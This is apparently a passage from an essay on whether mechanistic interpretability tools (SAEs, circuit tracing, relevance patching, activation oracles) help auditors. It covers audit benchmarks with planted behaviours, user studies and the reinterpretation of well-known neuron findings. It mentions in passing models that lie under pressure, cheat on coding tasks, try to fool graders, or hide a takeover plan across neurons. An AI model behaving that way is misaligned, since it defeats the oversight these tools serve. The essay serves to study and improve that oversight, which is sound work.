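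The middle column shows how the confounder works. A team that compared relevance patching only with the baseline would report an uplift of 6.4 points, but asking the model gives an uplift of 8.8. When the model's explanation is missing or misleading, asking helps little or does harm, and relevance patching gives a real uplift of about four points.

Relevance patching is a refinement of gradients, which measure how much the model's decision would change if part of the input changed slightly. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so *Pando* provides evidence that looking inside a model can help. But the tools most like those in the famous case studies gave no reliable benefit. These included a version of circuit tracing related to the method behind the Haiku attribution graphs.

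Zhong and colleagues' explanation resembles the one from CHIVE. For the five facts in the car-buying decisions that have only two possible values, they measured how much each method's scores depended on whether a fact was part of the rule. Being part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the scores from relevance patching, but at most about 2% for the SAE methods and the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored. Such a tool can show that the model represents a car's colour without showing whether the colour affects the decision.

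The SAEs and transcoders were at a disadvantage because Google had trained them on the ordinary version of Gemma, so they may lack features for rules that Zhong and colleagues added later. An AI research agent also spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on these results, including SAE features and attention weights, but it beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

### SAEs against simple probes

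Doubts about SAEs had grown before any of these agent experiments. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes as detectors of harmful requests. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and learns the weights from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature could not separate even the training examples well. A classifier that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Partly because of these results, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

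This test suited the probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. The usual argument for SAEs is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. A year later, *AuditBench* tested something much closer to that use, and SAEs still gave little benefit.

Newer tools also have trouble beating simple alternatives. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares ways of detecting misconduct such as lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. Activation oracles averaged 0.796 on the same scale as CHIVE's scores, while a separate, more capable model that only read the transcripts averaged 0.828.

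### Do these tests suit the tools?

Planted behaviours are artificial and may not resemble the ones that auditors care about. Defenders of the tools can raise this as an objection, but the artificiality seems to favour the tools, because a planted behaviour often leaves traces in the activations that have nothing to do with the prompt. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a word secret, and an investigator can find the word by looking for a concept that is active as the model begins its reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the same tools did well in auditing games and failed on CHIVE, where the cause of the behaviour was usually visible in the prompt.

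*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by planting the same three harmless habits in small models in several ways. One habit was to favour Italian food whenever a conversation turned to cooking. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then measured how often an investigator using an activation oracle could identify it. The investigator was right 41% of the time on average for directly trained models, and 16% for models that had learned the habit only by imitating a directly trained model's answers. The rate was about 11% when the habit was mixed into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might really arise. The models were tiny and the habits benign, so these figures may not hold for larger models, but they suggest that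 games with planted behaviours overstate how well the tools would do in practice.

The objection that CHIVE's behaviours are too simple is stronger. Many are coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. Karvonen and colleagues accept that a model may have a more distinct representation of something more sophisticated, such as an attempt to fool a grader, which would make it easier for a tool to read. They add that failure on simple behaviours with checkable causes is still not encouraging for harder ones.

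CHIVE also excludes interventions, for a good reason, but the best Haiku case studies were convincing because of their interventions. The experiment therefore tests reading activations and provides little evidence about attribution graphs followed by interventions on the model. *Pando* tested circuit tracing, but only by giving its output to another AI system that could not run follow-up experiments.

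Whether a tool is more useful than the transcript alone may also depend on who reads the transcript. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer facts about a text, such as its author's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B did better with natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. The descriptions therefore brought out information in the small model's activations that it couldn't report, but a stronger model didn't need them.

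In CHIVE, *AuditBench* and *Pando*, the investigator is more capable than the model it studies, which makes the baseline hard to beat. A company examining its most advanced model may have no stronger model to read the transcripts, so a tool could add more there than it did in these tests.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's internals hold useful information that current tools miss. The study that compared activation oracles with transcript reading also trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate "observer" role. The observer averaged 0.907, well above both methods. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer benefited from sharing the model's internals. But when the researchers let each method reason before answering, the observer roughly matched the best outside reader. Karvonen and colleagues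 ran a similar check on CHIVE's claims and found that models predicted their own behaviour no better than another model with the same training.

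## Can people who did not build the tool use it as well?

The AI agents in those comparisons were new to their tools, as is almost everyone who didn't help build them. When a newcomer does badly with a tool, either the tool isn't very useful or the newcomer hasn't yet learned to use it.

A fair test of whether outsiders can use a tool as well as its builders has to measure both groups with and without it. If both groups are measured only with the tool, the builders may do better simply because they are better researchers. Suppose builders solve 70% of a set of problems with their tool and 60% without it, while outsiders solve 50% with it and 40% without it. The builders solve more problems, but the tool raises both groups' success rates by 10 percentage points, so the outsiders gain as much from it.

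### What the builders have that others lack

The builders' advantage has several parts, and some are much easier to pass on than others:

| Advantage | What an outsider could be given | What an outsider must learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model and computing power | Open models, trained transcoders, a website that makes the graphs | Very little |
| Practice with the interface | Tutorials, worked examples, a simpler display | Where to look first among hundreds of nodes |
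| Knowing when the tool fails | A list of known failures, success rates by type of prompt | How to recognise a failure that isn't on the list |
| A feel for feature labels | The texts behind each label | Which labels to doubt and how to check them |
| Colleagues to ask | A named person who answers questions | What to ask |

Access to the tool changed first. By June 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme had released Circuit Tracer, an open-source library that makes attribution graphs for open models. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) announced it along with a video, a notebook of working code and a website where anyone can generate graphs. Emmanuel Ameisen, the methods paper's lead author, argues in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* that newcomers can contribute to interpretability without much computing power, sometimes on a laptop, and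 that they have fewer concepts to learn than in an older field such as physics.

That is true of reading graphs, but training the transcoder behind them is much harder. Neuronpedia reports that storing the activations from every layer of a model with 1 billion parameters, for a billion tokens of text, takes more than 130 terabytes. Researchers can avoid this by working through smaller batches, but they still need memory for the transcoder itself. Each feature needs a separate pattern for its own layer and for every later one, so a model with L layers needs

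L × (L + 1) / 2

sets of patterns. That is 136 sets for 16 layers and 528 for 32. Most outsiders therefore use transcoders that somebody else has trained, and can study only the models that have one. In August 2025, Circuit Tracer supported three models, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed, so outsiders can't repeat the original case studies on the original model.

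Feature labels are harder to hand over because even the builders get them wrong. In 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude with one feature, labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", held permanently on, and the model brought the bridge into almost every answer. Ameisen says the researchers realised only later that the feature was closer to representing awe at the bridge's beauty. A host of the same interview had made an imitation with Google's Gemma by turning up features labelled as names of places and as the word "golden" in awards and honours, neither of which mentions a bridge. Outsiders can evidently get a striking effect from published features, but the effect doesn't show that the labels are right. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives a plainer example of a misleading label in its title.

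Builders also have a better idea of when to give up. If each prompt has an independent 25% chance of success, roughly the rate in the Haiku study, the probability that a new user's first four prompts all fail is

0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

even if that user is as skilled as the builders. Nearly a third of newcomers would see four failures in a row, and they might well conclude that the tool is useless or that they are.

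Some of a tool's failures also look like successes. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition don't recover this structure and instead show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of inputs. According to Neuronpedia, transcoders can shatter such geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not shape. A newcomer with only the graph could reasonably conclude that the model has memorised a table. Builders have documented this problem, but a newcomer still has to know that it applies to the graph on the screen.

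Day-to-day judgement is probably the hardest part to write down, and people usually learn it from colleagues. Ameisen says that having an idea is often easier than running the experiment successfully and interpreting it correctly, and that the most productive people quickly find the shortest way to check an idea.

Several teams have tried to build some of the skill into software. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features so that people have less labelling to do. *ADAG* (2026) groups features that play similar roles in the graph, has one language model propose a description of each group, and has another score the description. Patel and colleagues found that their system's groups were as interpretable as those made by people, according to automated measures. If those measures are sound, a newcomer no longer needs to learn how to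 group features. Somebody still has to decide whether the resulting explanation is true, and a newcomer may find it harder to question groups they did not make themselves.

### What outside groups did with circuit tracing

In August 2025, a little over four months after Anthropic's two papers, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint report on circuit tracing by Anthropic and the outside groups whose replications Neuronpedia hosts. EleutherAI and Goodfire had each implemented the method themselves, as had the fellows who wrote Circuit Tracer.

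These versions reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma-2-2B's graph, for example, also had both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. The graphs were generally sensible, though nobody could interpret some parts and others were missing. The researchers found the mechanisms in these small models less "exciting" than those in Haiku. They also found that in many cases the error nodes, which represent the transcoder's mistakes, were so prevalent that nobody could trace the important circuits.

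Outsiders have also used the tool to find new things. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied how a small Llama model reads ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the start of the next clause. In the graphs, they found features that track where a clause ends, and intervening on those features changed how the model continued the fragment. This is better evidence that people who did not build the tool can use it than a repeat of the Dallas example, because nobody had shown them the answer.

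Goodfire studied a task that other researchers had already explained using other methods, so its results can be compared with theirs. In this task, GPT-2, an early language model, is given the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and should continue it with a number above 11. Goodfire largely followed Anthropic's method and found relevant features without special adjustments. One was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't seem to help with the task.

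The graph differed somewhat from the earlier account, mainly because many of its features responded to only a narrow range of inputs. The researchers think the transcoder probably caused this, since its training rewards it for using few features at a time. Knowing the earlier account helped them suspect this. A user with no earlier work to compare the graph with might have reported the narrow features as a discovery about GPT-2.

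By the time of the joint report, people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia's website. This is good evidence that people were interested and that graphs had become easy to make, but it doesn't show how many of the graphs led to a correct explanation. There is also little evidence of how long the work took. We know from the dates that two outside groups rebuilt the method and got results within about four months, but not how many people or hours they needed. The joint report suggests that researchers start measuring the time from noticing a new behaviour to finding a correct hypothesis, and use it to compare tools.

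These users were also unusual in being interpretability specialists, mostly at well-equipped organisations. They could ask builders for help, because Lindsey and Ameisen were among the report's core contributors. Their work shows that the method transfers to other specialists who have that kind of support. It is much weaker evidence about whether an engineer at an ordinary company could use the method on a misbehaving model without that support.

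Outside use has kept growing. Neuronpedia (2026) lists a program to help people replicate interpretability papers and a version of circuit tracing that also traces attention, which the original graphs took as given. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers academic researchers a library for training their own transcoders and a simpler interface where they can group features and intervene on a whole group at once.

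### Tests with human users

Researchers have occasionally tested interpretability tools on people who didn't build them. One of the clearest tests was of feature visualisation, whose developers, including Chris Olah, had presented its synthetic images in striking galleries.

Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could use reference images to predict what activates a given part of a network. Participants saw a set of reference images for one part, then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated that part. The reference images were either synthetic or, as a simple baseline, ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

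| Reference images | Several images | One image |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (feature visualisation) | 82% | 65% |
| Ordinary photographs | 92% | 73% |

The synthetic images clearly helped, so a case study that reported only the 82% would have been accurate. But people made fewer than half as many mistakes with the photographs (8% against 18%), and they were also faster and more confident. Experts and lay people both did better with the photographs, so lack of expertise can't explain the difference. The photographs also did better for both hand-picked and random parts of the network.

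A synthetic image made by feature visualisation can isolate what causes a neuron to activate, whereas photographs show what tends to occur together. If every photograph that activates a neuron shows a dog on grass, the neuron might detect either the dog or the grass. The task also somewhat favoured the baseline, because participants had to judge photographs. Even so, a user who mainly wants to predict what will activate a neuron should start with the simpler method of looking at photographs that activate it.

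In the same year, Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied professionals using tools that were already popular. One was a generalised additive model, which makes predictions by adding up a separate contribution from each input:

prediction = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

Plotting each g shows, for example, how predicted income changes with age. The other tool, SHAP, divides a more complicated model's prediction into contributions from its inputs. Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

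These charts are much simpler than an attribution graph, and the users worked with data for a living. The designers presumably knew what the charts meant, so a case study by them would have shown what a careful reader can learn from the charts but not the mistakes that other readers make.

Both studies are dated, since neither involved a modern language model or the current tools. Among newer work, *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) comes closest to testing circuit tracing on outsiders. ELIA shows people circuit-tracing graphs and two other kinds of analysis, with explanations written by an AI system. The main circuit graph often overwhelmed users because it showed too much at once. They frequently relied on the person running the session for context, and asked for summaries and a display that could adapt to their level.

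Participants reached similar levels of comprehension whatever their previous experience with language models. Good explanations may make up for a lack of background, but help from someone in the room could also have evened out the differences. Understanding an explanation is also easier than producing one. A person who can follow the Dallas graph after someone else has labelled it may not know how to interpret an unlabelled graph of an unfamiliar behaviour.

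*CafGa* (2025) asked novices to produce explanations that score how much each part of a text mattered to a model's answer. The participants, who had never worked with such explanations, watched a video, practised, made explanations for five tasks of increasing complexity, and rated how usable and useful the tool was. In a second stage, participants chose the most helpful of three explanations. This is a reasonable way to find out what people like, but ratings of usefulness are weak evidence of uplift, because the programmers in METR's trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

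*ReTrace* (2025) studies the reasoning that models write out rather than their internal activity, but its design could be used to test circuit tracing. Each participant uses two interactive displays and the plain text, and the researchers compare comprehension, time, effort and trust. A study that replaced the displays with an attribution graph and the plain text with a chance to edit the prompt would directly test whether the graph helps people who didn't build it. The *PatchLens* trial also had a comparison group, but it was too small to settle much.

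### What human–computer interaction research accepts such evidence for

Interpretability researchers openly report using their own tools. In human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use technology, researchers have argued for years about what designers can learn from using their own systems. Carman Neustaedter and Phoebe Sengers interviewed 11 established HCI researchers about this in 2012. According to *A Sample of One* (Lucero, Desjardins and colleagues, 2019), they found that the practice was common but rarely reported, because it seemed incompatible with accepted research methods.

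Neustaedter and Sengers call the practice autobiographical design and consider it legitimate under certain conditions. Desjardins and Ball (2018), in *Revealing Tensions in Autobiographical Design in HCI*, list five: the designer has a genuine need for the system, the system really works, the designer can change it quickly, the designer keeps careful records, and the designer uses it for a long time. This evidence can show how a system fits into someone's life over months or years, what goes wrong, and what to improve. It describes the designer's experience in depth, but it can't show how typical that experience is.

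Interpretability case studies meet some of these conditions better than others. Anthropic's investigation of why a model replied in the wrong language met a genuine need, because the company had to fix the model. The Dallas prompt did not, because the capital of Texas was already known. Desjardins and Ball would be less strict about this. They find that genuine need is often mixed with curiosity and other motives, and mainly ask designers to be honest about their motives. Record-keeping may be the most useful condition to adopt. A diary of every attempted graph would also show newcomers what the builders did when the tool didn't help.

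A second line of HCI research concerns toolkits, which programmers use to build other things. Ledo, Houben and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation Strategies for HCI Toolkit Research*, examined 68 papers that introduced toolkits. Of these, 66 included a demonstration of what the toolkit could do, 19 of them with no other evaluation, and 35 included a study of other people using it. By that standard, it is normal for interpretability researchers to present a tool through their own examples.

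Ledo and colleagues accept a demonstration as an existence proof that people can combine a toolkit's parts to do what its makers say, but warn that it may not show that anyone except the makers can use the toolkit. They hold that, in general, an evaluation should follow from a paper's claims, so a team needs a user study if it says its tool will help auditors, but not if it claims only to have made a discovery possible.

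They are also wary of user studies, because researchers may choose tasks that suit the toolkit and often recruit students as stand-ins for professionals. A toolkit can also be easy to use without being useful. People who take a toolkit home usually get instructions and direct access to its creators, which ordinary users won't have. The same caution applies to the outside groups who tried circuit tracing, since they had unusually good access to its creators.

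Long-term case studies of outside experts may be the method that best fits interpretability. *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* (Shneiderman and Plaisant, 2006) proposed them for data exploration software, which is hard to evaluate for much the same reasons. Discoveries are rare, experts differ, and a short laboratory task looks nothing like research. In these studies, three to five experts use the tool on their own problems for weeks or months. The tool's makers train them to expert level, improve the tool when they ask, and record successes and failures.

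In one such study, five people agreed to use a data-analysis tool and be observed for about an hour a week for up to six weeks. Two dropped out, but the other three, a biologist, a statistician and a meteorologist, all made important discoveries, including a strong association between a gene and body composition. *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, from HCIL, the University of Maryland laboratory where the method originated, judges success by whether the analysts succeed in their own work. Some of these studies have led to joint papers in journals in the analysts' fields.

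In an equivalent study of circuit tracing, researchers would train four engineers at other companies and follow them for three months as they investigate their own models. As Shneiderman and Plaisant recommend, the researchers would first document how the engineers already work, as a rough baseline. They would also encourage the engineers to use the best tool for each problem, so that nobody uses an attribution graph just to please its makers. If the engineers went back to editing prompts by the second month, that would clearly count against the tool.

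Shneiderman and Plaisant admit that it is often hard to attribute a success to the software, since new colleagues or ideas may have contributed. Help from the tool's makers could also explain it. This method can show that outsiders achieve things they care about while using a tool, and how they do it, but it doesn't measure how much the tool helped, as a controlled trial would.

### The reply that expert instruments need training

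Builders can reply that a tool for specialists doesn't have to suit novices. Nobody would judge an MRI scanner by whether people who had never seen a scan could read its images. If reading an attribution graph takes training, as Lindsey and colleagues say, then a test of untrained people, or of AI agents new to the tool, mostly measures their lack of training.

HCI research largely supports this reply. Ledo and colleagues note that people often need to use a toolkit extensively before it becomes familiar, so an early test can be an unfair comparison. Shneiderman and Plaisant train their users for the same reason. A tool that only 20 people can operate could still be worth having if they work at the company whose models need examining.

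The reply does make training part of the cost, though. Suppose it takes 40 hours to learn attribution graphs. With the graphs, an investigator saves eight hours on the quarter of problems where they work and wastes one hour on the rest. The average saving per problem is

0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 hours

so the investigator has to take on 32 problems before the training pays for itself. Somebody who examines models every week would reach that point in about eight months. An engineer who does so twice a year would need 16 years, and would do better to ask a specialist or stick to simpler methods. The same tool could therefore be a good investment for Anthropic and a poor one for most of the people who read about it.

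If outsiders do badly because they lack practice, as the builders reply, they should improve with practice and eventually do better with the tool than equally experienced people do without it. A team could test this by training a dozen newcomers, giving them new problems every week, and choosing at random which problems they may use the tool on. If the uplift from the tool starts below zero and rises above it by the tenth week, the builders were right about training, and they can tell new users how long it takes for the tool to help. If the newcomers become fluent with the tool but the uplift stays at zero, more training is unlikely to help.

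## Do the findings survive a second look?

Uplift counts only correct answers, so a case study whose explanation turns out to be wrong adds nothing to it. Suppose researchers investigate ten cases. Without a tool, they explain five correctly and admit they can't explain the rest. With the tool, they explain the same five correctly, give wrong explanations for three more and give up on two. The uplift is zero, but the team now has eight apparent successes to publish instead of five, and other people may build on the three wrong ones.

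Such mistakes are hard to spot because the same team often proposes the explanation, labels the features and judges whether the labels fit. They may go unnoticed until somebody examines the same network again.

### The cat-and-car neuron

One of the field's most famous neurons is in InceptionV1, an early network that classifies photographs. In 2020, *Zoom In* presented it as a neuron that responds to unrelated things: "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*).

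Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, which does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. If so, people have to separate the concepts before they can study the network, and SAEs are a way to do that. Interpreting a few neurons therefore influenced which tools the field built.

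In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the main examples. He now thinks the neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape that both share. The Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

In a passage reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Cammarata says he had looked hundreds of times over the years at the grid of images that activate this neuron. When he finally spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might all show, the answer was obvious almost immediately. If he is right, the tool displayed the right images, but its expert users drew the wrong conclusion. The AI agents in *AuditBench* made a similar mistake when they misunderstood a useful clue.

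Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition, a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. He now says no later neuron uses that combination. It was the only such circuit they published and the only one he saw. The circuit served as an existence proof, so if his new account is correct, it did not show that superposition occurs, though superposition could still occur in other networks.

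Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. When he retrained it with the original architecture, the deep layers were still messy. This experiment also supports his view that the architecture caused much of the mess, although whether a neuron is "easy to interpret" is still a judgement.

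### How firm is the new interpretation?

The V-shape account is itself a case study in which the researcher was also the user. Cammarata picked the neuron, proposed the label and decided it fitted. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup that stands to gain if people believe networks are readable.

A clever enough person can find something in common among almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay about Cammarata's work, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, insulin and cigarette-wrapping machines. The list looks random until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. The example shows that people can miss a real pattern, but also that they could easily invent one.

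A label is more trustworthy if people can use it to predict how the neuron will respond to new images. Suppose a person who knows only the label "V shape" sees 20 new images, none showing cats or cars, and has to pick the ten that activate the neuron. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten images from 20, so a perfect score would almost certainly mean the label was informative. The dobermann and the snail's shell are useful evidence of this kind, especially if Cammarata predicted the neuron's response before he checked it.

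His figures for language models attracted even more attention than the V shape:

| Year and model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpreted, by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2026, GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| 2026, Qwen3-32B | Neuron "poles" with one main job | About 90% |

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. The first two rows concern the same model, an early one from OpenAI with 307,200 neurons, but their figures measure different things, so they don't show that the share of understandable neurons has risen fortyfold. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe the 2023 method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model wrote an explanation of a neuron, another step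 predicted the neuron's activity from that explanation, and the score depended on how well the prediction matched the real activity. A neuron with one clear meaning could therefore fail because the AI of 2023 explained it badly. The 2026 figure is the share of neurons that Cammarata, working with much better AI tools, judged to have one main meaning.

The size of the sample is not the problem. With 500 neurons, the 95% margin of error is about

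1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points either way. The definition matters far more. Cammarata explains that the share depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researchers ignore it, and on what they regard as one thing. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A strict judge might count three meanings there and a lenient one might count a single theme. He advises against relying on any single score, and says he included a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

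Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and several of the examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The Hindustan Times reports another worry that people may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and correct labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan.

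Goodfire has since tested its labels more rigorously. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second AI system could distinguish a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted the strong activations that its description predicted, they undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could undo. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

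The last two results are better evidence than the first because the first used random text, which is an easy comparison. A vague label such as "ships" would separate a passage about the Titanic from most random passages, but not from one about the Lusitania. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

The first outside check had mixed results. Tigges and colleagues had found that their model could run without the weakest 92.2% of certain neurons on each token with only a 2.9% rise in prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which fits Goodfire's account, but they needed more neurons in total. The number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the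 largest. Goodfire's figure also left out a part of the network that is active on every token. With that part included, Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, rather than 7.8%. The check covered how many neurons matter, not whether their labels are right. The pseudonymous team has promised a separate test of the 90% figure.

Work by researchers elsewhere also supports the idea that many neurons are readable, whatever the exact percentage. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally do better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This comparison is a more direct measure of how useful it is to read neurons.

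### Two explanations of one mechanism

A rival team can also re-examine a finding. In mathematics, a group is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The ways of shuffling a pack of cards form a group, because one shuffle followed by another amounts to a third. Researchers train small networks to learn such rules because the correct answers are known exactly and the networks are simple enough to study in full.

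Two peer-reviewed studies, published in 2023 and 2024, gave conflicting explanations of how these networks perform the task. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study brought the two accounts into one framework and showed that each was partly right. The two accounts had been impossible to compare directly because their experimental methods differed.

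For example, suppose a network learns to add hours on a 12-hour clock, so that 8 + 7 gives 3. One team reports that the network finds the remainder when each number is divided by 3 and by 4, which together identify the hour. Another reports that the network turns each number into angles and adds those. But an angle that advances by 120° every hour returns to its starting point every three hours, so it contains the same information as the remainder after dividing by 3. Similarly, an angle that advances by 90° every hour gives the remainder after dividing by 4, so both teams are describing the same activations.

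Both accounts predict every sum correctly. Both also predict that deleting the 120° angle would leave the network unable to distinguish 3 o'clock from 7 or 11, so this intervention supports them equally. The researchers would learn more by setting the angle halfway between two hours, since only the second account predicts what the network should do in that case.

Researchers can arrive at two credible explanations of even a tiny network with known answers, so a neat explanation of a large language model needs more checking. But the dispute is also fairly encouraging, because other researchers could study the same kind of network and work out how the two explanations fitted together.

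Lan and colleagues want to make that process routine. They propose a public platform where people can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that are too small for a paper. The community would turn lessons from these posts into guidelines for auditing claims, such as testing an explanation on unfamiliar inputs, running the method on random models and reporting negative cases. They also propose a record of which claims depend on which others. With such a record, someone who doubted the cat-and-car neuron could have looked up the later work that relied on it.

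The proposal has no results yet. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say nobody should trust an audit system until it has been tested and refined. They also accept that researchers do not yet agree on good practice.

### Running the analyses again

Some mistakes take less judgement to find. Anyone with a study's code and data can check whether the code runs and produces the published numbers. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator that makes these checks on mechanistic interpretability research.

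They tested the evaluator on 30 pieces of research: ten code repositories that people had written to accompany papers, ten attempts by AI agents to replicate established results, and ten open-ended investigations by AI agents. The evaluator checked whether the claims matched the evidence, whether the code ran and gave the same results, and whether the findings held for new data or models. Three of the paper's authors worked through the same checklists by hand, with one person assigned to each piece.

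The human experts found 87 failures. The evaluator found 67 of these and 51 others. If all of these failures are real, there were at least 138, of which the experts caught 63% and the evaluator 86%. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per piece, or about 66 hours overall, and the evaluator was faster. Limited time may be why the experts missed so much, since most of the extra failures concerned reproducing results or extending them to new cases, which takes people the longest.

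Over 90% of the pieces had at least one failure of reproducibility, and 80% had at least one mismatch between claims and evidence. These figures don't mean that most published findings in the field are wrong. Two-thirds of the pieces were the work of AI agents, and many of the failures were missing packages or programming errors that someone could fix. The evaluator was also strict. It checked each piece three times and failed an item if any of the three checks failed it. If a single check raises a false alarm 5% of the time, three independent checks raise at least one with probability

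1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

Other failures affected the results themselves. An AI agent replicating a study of how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the model. The evaluator's rerun gave a higher correlation, 0.72, and the evaluator traced the difference to the agent using only some of the examples. Nobody could have found the discrepancy from the report alone.

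Careful reading is a poor substitute for repeating the work. When Bai and colleagues stopped the evaluator from running code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% on average, partly because it failed too many items.

Running the code again would not have corrected the misreading of the cat-and-car neuron. InceptionV1 would have produced the same images, and the researchers could have misread them in the same way.

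### Features in a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. Heap and colleagues did this with SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained SAEs on the original and random versions, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. It was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the explanation to decide whether those were the words that activated the feature.

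In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models. The researchers also ran a version of the trained model in which every word received new random numbers each time it appeared. Features from that version scored close to chance.

The difference between these controls suggests that the meaning comes from the words themselves, as in the test of BERT with random weights. If the network treats the word "however" consistently, an SAE can find a feature for it, and an AI system can correctly explain that feature as "the word however". The explanation's high score is therefore not evidence of what the model learned in training.

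Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. They used the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of the feature's activity that falls on one token. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models, it tended to stay low, so their features remained tied to one or a few tokens.

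The control therefore undermines the argument that a feature must be important to the model because people or AI systems can describe it, but it doesn't show that SAE features in trained models are meaningless. Small random models scored noticeably worse than small trained ones, and earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess-playing models also found clear differences between trained and random models.

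A sensible feature label in a case study needs further support, such as the Haiku study's swaps of Texas for other places. A random network could not have passed that test, because it has no knowledge of state capitals.

### Is revision a weakness?

Defenders of case studies can reply that sciences normally revise their early findings. Lan and colleagues want stricter standards, but they think it is good for a new field to begin freely and flexibly. They believe the field now has enough experience to set standards.

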